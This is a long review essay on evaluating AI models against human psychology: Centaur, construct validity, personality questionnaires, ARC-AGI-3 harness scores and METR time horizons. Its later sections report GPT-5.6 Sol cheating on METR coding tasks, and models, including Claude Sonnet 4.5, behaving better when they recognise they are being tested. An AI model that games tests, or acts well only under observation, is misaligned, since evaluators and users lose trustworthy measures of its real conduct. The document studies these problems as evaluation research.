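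The results refute the claim that these models ignore what happened in the experiment. They probably exaggerate how much that information improves the predictions, because the models had never been trained on text full of phrases like "some points", and unfamiliar text alone can push a model's score below chance. To find out how well past choices alone predict behaviour, someone would have to train a model on nothing else.

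Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The models' predictions hardly changed in an odd-one-out task where each set of objects is independent of the last. They changed a lot, as they should, in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

Removing the instructions makes the model's predictions only slightly worse, but this need not be a flaw, since a reader can often work out the rules of a game from a long record of someone playing it. The misleading instructions are a better test. If the text tells people to press the same key every time, most will do it, whatever the earlier trials looked like. A model that still predicts ordinary play has learned what people usually do in that experiment, but not how they respond to different instructions.

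### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

Orr and colleagues had suspected that a much smaller model might do as well as Centaur, and Oh and Gobet found that it could. They fine-tuned fourteen models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and compared them with their own reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur when they added enough extra weights to train. When they added fewer, they needed a model with 3 or 8 billion weights to match it.

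Fine-tuning improved the average score by 0.188, about ten times the 0.019 gained by going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. More participants would not have helped much either, because each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain than the one before.

Binz and a larger group of colleagues have since assembled Psych-201, which is three and a half times the size of Psych-101. Oh and Gobet tested their models on eighteen experiments from it that the models had never seen. The eight models they compared most closely had been within 0.028 of one another on familiar experiments, but on the new ones the gap between best and worst was 0.244, and larger models did clearly better.

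All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had 14 billion weights, on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. Most of what the smaller models had learned from the ten million choices in Psych-101 was therefore less useful in a new experiment than the general knowledge of a larger model not trained on that dataset. This should worry anyone who hopes to use such a model beyond its training. Nobody has published cognitive models for Psych-201, so the results don't show whether explicit theories would have done better.

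The success of the small models also makes Centaur's accuracy weaker evidence of how people think. Models of different sizes and designs reached nearly the same score, so we can't use the score to choose one design as a description of the mind. Shah and colleagues make the related point that a match between people and a single model shows at most that such a model can produce the behaviour.

### Predicting a choice and simulating a person

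Binz and colleagues also hope that psychologists will use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. The model would then have to produce a whole session by itself, adding each of its choices to the history it uses for the next. Good predictions don't guarantee good simulations. Suppose people playing two slot machines repeat their last choice 90% of the time. A model that uses only this pattern to predict their choices will score 0.33, far better than guessing. But when it plays by itself, it will stay with either machine for long stretches, while people gradually move to the better one.

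Centaur behaved much like people in three tests. In a slot-machine task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players planned their routes, some repeated choices that had been rewarded and some did both, in proportions similar to those among real players. In a social game, it predicted other people's choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial opponent's with 35%; people had also found the artificial opponent harder to predict.

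Musslick, Namazova and others (2025) set out the standards a simulated participant should meet and found that Centaur falls short. Its predictions were accurate, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's. They don't require a simulator to model mechanisms, and they compare a good one to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They object that Centaur doesn't reproduce well-known effects reliably enough for psychologists to trust it with experiments nobody has run, which are the ones they would most want to use it for.

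### Whether prediction can become a theory

Orr and colleagues argue that better simulations would not make Centaur a theory of the mind, because a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms. They see Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour. This is close to Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, but Orr and colleagues also have a more practical argument. A theory such as ACT-R rules out memories becoming easier to retrieve as time passes, or people repeating actions that are never rewarded. Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it. And if its predictions had failed, nobody would know whether the cause was the training text, the network's design or a particular weight. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult for ideas too vague to test.

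Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions that experiments can refute, and it is certainly wrong about the 256 digits, so the insult doesn't quite fit. But it lacks an account of which assumption to change when a prediction fails. A psychologist whose memory theory fails can adjust the size of the store or the speed of forgetting, and each change has consequences for other experiments. Centaur's builders can add the failed case to the training data, which may or may not help with the next one.

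The same group went further in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026). They imagine an infallible demon that compares what Centaur does in different experiments. The demon finds that in every experiment Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts how the story continues. By this argument, all 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments are the same task, and Centaur isn't general at all.

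The story comparison explains the digits well, because a reader can look back at a list that the character has to remember. But the demon's conclusion depends on how coarsely the demon describes the procedure. A laptop that plays chess and then does the accounts is also repeating one procedure, fetching an instruction and carrying it out, but that description leaves out what distinguishes chess from accounting. Researchers can find out whether Centaur uses different internal steps for slot machines and for lists of digits only by examining its internal activity, as Lindsey and colleagues did to study how Claude adds numbers.

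Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. It predicted them better than Llama's activity did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. When people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation with brain activity by an average of only 0.007. Orr and colleagues reasonably object that a brain and a model may both carry information about the task without processing it in the same way, just as two different kinds of thermometer rise and fall together.

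In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much of the human mechanism Centaur lacks, using LAPITHS, their framework for judging claims that an AI system is humanlike. They take four requirements from accounts of how people do the two-step task: learning from each reward as it arrives, combining the odds of each trip with the value of its destination, keeping information in mind between choices, and having limited capacity to do so. They judge that Centaur meets only the third. It scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure, 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half of the total score, which is 0.42.

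Da Pelo and colleagues' conclusion about limited memory agrees with the digit test. Their conclusion about combining odds and values is less well supported, because they base it on Centaur having no explicit component for combining them. Centaur may still have learned to do this, since the Othello network had no explicit board either, and researchers found a representation of the board in its activity.

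They also tried to show that ordinary language models could match Centaur without its training. For the two-step task, they gave five such models a file of information about the rewards, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, against Centaur's published 0.51 (lower is better). But the file included information about the reward on the current trial, which a player learns only after choosing. When the researchers withheld that information from two of the models, their scores rose to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing. This leaves little support for the claim that Centaur's results are easy to reproduce without fine-tuning. The argument that good predictions don't establish a humanlike mechanism doesn't depend on that claim, and it already followed from Moore's machines.

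### A ceiling for explicit theories

Oh and Gobet accept that fine-tuned models explain nothing about how people produce their choices. They propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. Suppose a theory of a two-option task scores 0.60, which is 0.09 better than guessing. From that score alone, a psychologist can't tell whether the rest of the behaviour is random or the theory is missing something. If a fine-tuned model scores 0.50 on the same choices, which is 0.19 better than guessing, she knows that the theory has captured only about half of what was predictable. She can also look at the choices where the gap between the two is widest, as Binz and colleagues did with the four experts.

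This approach had worked before Centaur. Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million people playing four-in-a-row, and found systematic errors in a theory of how players search for moves. Peterson and colleagues used a network trained on about 13,000 gambles to find regularities that none of the 21 existing theories accounted for. Both groups needed a very large amount of data about a single task. The expert-ratings experiment had fewer than 100 participants, but Centaur could make up for the lack of data.

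"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for such an estimate, because if one model scores 0.50, a better model might still score 0.45. A theory that predicts worse than the model has missed something, but even one that predicts equally well may have missed patterns that the model also missed. The comparison can also be unfair if the model uses people's earlier choices and the theory isn't allowed to use them. Oh and Gobet recommend these estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, because their models' scores varied so much in other kinds.

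A predictive model used in this way establishes what psychologists have to explain, roughly as Herrnstein's matching law did for researchers studying choice. Unlike such a model, however, the matching law fits on one line, and a reader can see at once what behaviour would contradict it.

### Results that would settle the dispute

The two sides could settle much of the argument about new conditions by agreeing on experiments in advance. They might give people lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40 digits, interrupt some of them while they rehearse, and tell others that they will be paid only for the last three digits. Before recruitment, a model like Centaur would have to generate complete sessions, and a theory such as ACT-R would have to make predictions using parameters from earlier work. If the fine-tuned model correctly predicted the list length at which people's recall fails and how payment changes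 what they recall, it would be hard to maintain that a model must include a mechanism to predict behaviour beyond its data. If it recalled all 40 digits while the memory theory predicted the pattern correctly, Bowers and colleagues would have shown that a model without a human memory limit can fail in new conditions.

Another experiment would test whether more varied data could solve the problem. Oh and Gobet reduced the number of participants in their training data but always kept all 160 experiments, so they couldn't measure the effect of variety. Someone could train models on 40, 80 and 160 experiments, with the same total number of choices, and test them on new experiments. If accuracy kept rising as the number of training experiments grew, collections like Psych-201 would be a promising solution.

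Orr and colleagues deny that prediction is enough, so no score can settle whether a model without mechanisms could lead to a theory of the mind. Their objection would be harder to maintain if theories found with such models went on to predict surprising results. A new experiment could test the formula for the four experts in this way. The formula uses the experts' order but not their accuracy, so if σ describes a stable preference, people should make the same choices when the experts are right 63%, 62%, 61% and 60% of the time as they did when the figures ran from 90% down to 60%. If people treat the four nearly equal experts as equals, the formula has failed, even though it fitted the original choices as well as Centaur did.

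## Whether the same test measures the same thing in people and machines

Children who know many words for their age usually do well on other mental tests too, so psychologists use vocabulary as a rough guide to general ability. This probably works because children pick up most words from hearing or reading them in use, and a child who is quick to work out meanings ends up knowing more. A dictionary app would get full marks on the same test, but its score would not suggest that it could solve puzzles.

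A psychologist can give and mark a vocabulary test without any theory of word learning. But to infer ability from the score, she relies on people acquiring words in roughly the same way. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called the justification for this kind of inference *construct validity*. Nearly all the evidence for the validity of human tests comes from people. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that psychologists' inferences depend on assumptions about how people work, and that we can't assume in advance that these hold for language models. To justify such inferences about machines, a tester can look for new evidence in their behaviour or find out how they get their answers.

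### Machines as experimental subjects

In 2019 Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of "machine behaviour", which would study AI systems much as biologists study animals. They meant it to include mechanism, which is one of the four subjects of the biologist Niko Tinbergen's questions they borrowed, along with development, function and evolution. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which describes software for running psychology experiments on language models, takes up their proposal but notes that the field lacks standard procedures. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) recommends such experiments to find patterns of behaviour that ordinary performance tests miss.

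Researchers found some of these patterns without tracing a network's internals. Thomas McCoy and colleagues started with the problem that language models learn to solve, as Anderson started with the problem that memory solves. Because training rewards a model for predicting probable text, they expected models to do worse when the right answer was an improbable sentence, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Models trained to reason step by step do much better, but probability still affects their accuracy.

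*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapted a well-known experiment on attention. In one human version, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla added to the image. Shin gave four models 64 written cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models did so in only 53%.

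Shin's single-author preprint used other language models to judge the answers. If the result holds up, hospitals need to know about it whatever the explanation. Models and radiologists may still fail for different reasons. The radiologists apparently didn't notice the gorilla, although many looked straight at it, while a model might detect the danger and leave it out because nobody asked. Shin claims only that the two are alike in what they report. To go further, a researcher could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes dangerous cases from safe ones while it describes the nodule.

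### Failing without lacking the ability

In 1965 Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam on a subject she knows well. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should take this distinction into account. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't assume machines have knowledge. They think researchers are rightly suspicious of models' successes but too ready to treat failures as evidence that the models lack competence.

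In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured how much a test's format affects the results. They tested four abilities in thirteen models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, using a more demanding format and a less demanding one. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, and tell it to answer 1 or 2. Or she can check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Asking is more demanding because the model has to interpret the question and match the numbers to the sentences.

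For most of the tests, Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. Suppose a small model gets 80% right in the easier format and 50% in the harder one, while a large model gets 95% and 90%. The gaps are

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.5/0.5) ≈ 1.39 for the small model, and ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 0.75 for the large one

For three of the four abilities, larger models had significantly smaller gaps. A tester who used only the harder format would therefore underestimate small models most. The easier format also revealed abilities earlier in training, much as babies look at a named object before they can say its name. These models are small by current standards and had no fine-tuning, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

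The remaining ability was resisting a tempting wrong answer. If a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, though many people first think of $3. The easier format compared only the probabilities of these two answers. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting one. The smaller models slightly favoured the correct one, but gave much more probability to other, odd answers. A small model could therefore beat a large one in this format without being able to solve the problem, so making a test less demanding doesn't always make it a better measure.

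Preparation also affects test results. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had been given instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did at least as well as the people.

This kind of argument could excuse any failure. For example, someone could claim that ELIZA is excellent at philosophy and fails only because it has to understand the questions. Millière and Rathkopf respond that we should find out which parts of the system caused the failure. If those parts contribute nothing when the system succeeds, the failure doesn't count against its competence. But then a claim about competence is partly a claim about internal mechanisms. Block made the same point about the claim that people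 could go on talking forever if they never got bored or died.

A tester can learn something about a failure without examining the system's internals, by changing the test's format and seeing whether the failure disappears. In other cases, outputs are a poor guide to what a system has learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied grokking (a delayed jump in performance on new problems) in small networks learning to add as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network could already have a general method and still do badly on new sums because memorised answers interfered.

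### Passing by another route

A student who copies from her neighbour performs well without being competent. A language model can do something similar if its training data included the test questions and answers. Testers often check for this by changing the questions, but the result can be hard to interpret.

Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on letter problems such as changing MNO in the same way that ABC changes to ABE, where the answer is MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used an alphabet with the letters in a different order, and the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems required counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter.

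The same drop in scores could mean that the models had passed the original test by a shortcut, or that they failed the new one for a reason unrelated to analogy. A tester could give the models a tool that reports each letter's position but doesn't solve the analogy. If their scores recovered, trouble with counting probably caused the drop. Otherwise, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would be more plausible.

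A model that solves a problem differently from people isn't necessarily using a shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit, which isn't how children learn to add. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that any such difference from people shows a lack of real competence. They judge a method by whether it is general and flexible, not by whether it is human. They also hold that a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, so they care about the process, as Block did, and would presumably accept his Martians as intelligent.

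One objection is that people are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language, and language models learn from what people have written. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but want them to use those abilities as a guide to what to look for and to revise the categories as they learn how models work.

### Questionnaires that change their meaning

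Psychologists have a standard behavioural check for whether a personality questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups. They use *factor analysis* to find answers that cluster together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to say that they like parties, while their answers about tidiness are largely separate. Questionnaires for the "Big Five" personality traits are designed to produce five such clusters. If the clusters don't appear in another group, the same score doesn't mean the same thing in both groups.

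The Big Five trait structure found in people doesn't seem to appear in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which Florian Dorner and colleagues gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models. The human structure was missing even where the usual measure of internal consistency looked acceptable. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Suppose a model gives both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved" a 4 out of 5. The scorer reverses the second answer to 2 and gets an average of 3. In a person, 3 would suggest moderate sociability, but this model has just agreed with both statements.

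*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires and found that a single dimension dominated the differences between models. That dimension was related to whether an item concerned inner life and, substantially, to how socially desirable the item was. Two models' anxiety scores might therefore differ mainly because one is more likely to describe itself as having feelings. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of themselves don't reliably match how they behave.

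Behavioural evidence was enough for these studies to show that the questionnaires don't transfer, but it doesn't establish what inside the network produces the answers.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings, but when both harnesses used the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

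The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect of such features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's hidden reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

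If a chess player forgot her plans after every move and had only the score sheet and a few notes, her results would depend on her note-taking as well as her chess. People who tried ARC-AGI-3 had no notepad, but they could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect. ARC Prize also has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same equipment, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

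The lower score therefore measures how Astra compares with other models when all have the same simple memory, and the higher score measures how well it plays with the memory its developer built for it. Both scores measure a model and harness together. Van Duijn and colleagues compare a harness's storage to a notebook that someone relies on, which some philosophers count as part of her mind. Testers can take either view, but they have to apply it consistently. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admitted that its earlier coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

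The choice of harness also changes how much other settings appear to affect scores. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With the Provider Adapter, its scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. One likely explanation is that a model without its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort working out the game again, as OpenAI observed with Sol.

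With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. This partly answers Chollet's objection that tests measure skill rather than learning, although this comparison counts only experience gained within the games.

Astra's notes give some evidence of how it plays. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation it devised for the games. Astra can use these notes on later moves, which makes them better evidence than an explanation written after the game. A researcher could test whether it uses them, without access to the model's weights, by changing one coordinate in the notes and seeing whether the next move changes to match.

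### One model with three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model would complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. The estimate comes from fitting a curve of the form

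p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This scale rates machines by how long tasks take people, so it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. That is roughly true of many programming tasks, but not of all tasks. A person multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand has to work out 10,000 single-digit products, while an ordinary computer program finishes almost instantly.

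In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours |

How the tester counts cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, cheats on five, and completes three of the other five honestly. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the tester leaves out the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

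The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, matters most to someone who wants to use the model for honest work, because it estimates how often the model will do the work without cheating. But it may underestimate what the model can do, just as a student caught copying may have known some of the answers. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing mark by any means, which matters to someone worried about whether tests can contain or detect bad behaviour. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating would be reasonable if the model cheated at random, but in Sol's case this removed the data for several of the longest tasks and left a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of Sol's capabilities.

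METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. If Sol then completed most of them honestly, the 11.3 hours would have reflected its choice of method more than a lack of ability. OpenAI also gave METR access to Sol's raw written reasoning, which may help show whether a shortcut was deliberate, if the reasoning accurately reflects what led to the action.

### Behaving differently in a test

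Language models, like people, can behave differently when there are signs that someone is assessing them, so a test may not show how they usually behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* describes research by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues on personality questionnaires. As the questions accumulated and it became easier to tell that this was an assessment, models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. More capable models showed a larger shift. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance.

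A purely behavioural approach has difficulty if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. A tester can normally make her sample of situations more representative by adding to it, but adding tests that the model also recognises won't reveal how it behaves elsewhere. She can make the tests more realistic or, where privacy allows, study records of real use. Neither fully solves the problem, because a more capable model may notice subtler signs that it is being tested, and rare but serious misbehaviour may not appear in the records.

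Researchers can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that distinguish obvious tests from ordinary requests, then see whether those patterns appear in a test meant to look real. They can also suppress the patterns and run the test again. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests after this intervention, which suggests that recognising the tests had contributed to its good behaviour. But suppressing activity can disturb a model in other ways, so researchers also need to measure the effect of suppressing unrelated patterns by a similar amount.

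### Trends without mechanisms

A theorist can sometimes predict how well future systems will perform without knowing how any of them work. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a *scaling law* to more than 400 language models. It predicts a model's loss, its average negative log-likelihood for the next token (as with Centaur, lower is better):

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

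Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens needs a similar amount of computation to train, but its predicted loss is 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on nearly all their tests. Other researchers later found errors in the published constants, but their corrected formula still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla.

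The number of weights is the only feature of the model's internals that appears in this law. The law relates training history to behaviour, as Skinner wanted, and engineers used it to decide what to build. But it predicts an average over all the text, and a loss of 1.94 doesn't show whether a model can subtract or reason by analogy. Hu and Frank's results suggest that the size at which an ability seems to appear depends partly on how the tester measures it. The law also doesn't cover the gains that developers get from later training or from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

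Time horizons are closer to what users care about. In March 2025 METR reported that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in the most recent data. Later that year it estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Forecasts further ahead depend heavily on which rate continues. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every four months by 64. The trend alone gives no reason to expect either rate, so a forecaster needs other evidence, such as how much computing power developers will have or whether gains from a new training method are becoming harder to get.

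The trend also stops being informative when the tasks are too short for the models. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, a little over two doublings. The interval for Sol with cheating left out covers nearly ten doublings, or more than three years of progress at four months per doubling. Longer tasks would narrow that interval, but they wouldn't settle how to count the cheating. If future models cheat more often, METR's usual rule could make their time horizons fall behind the trend even while their ability to do long tasks kept growing.
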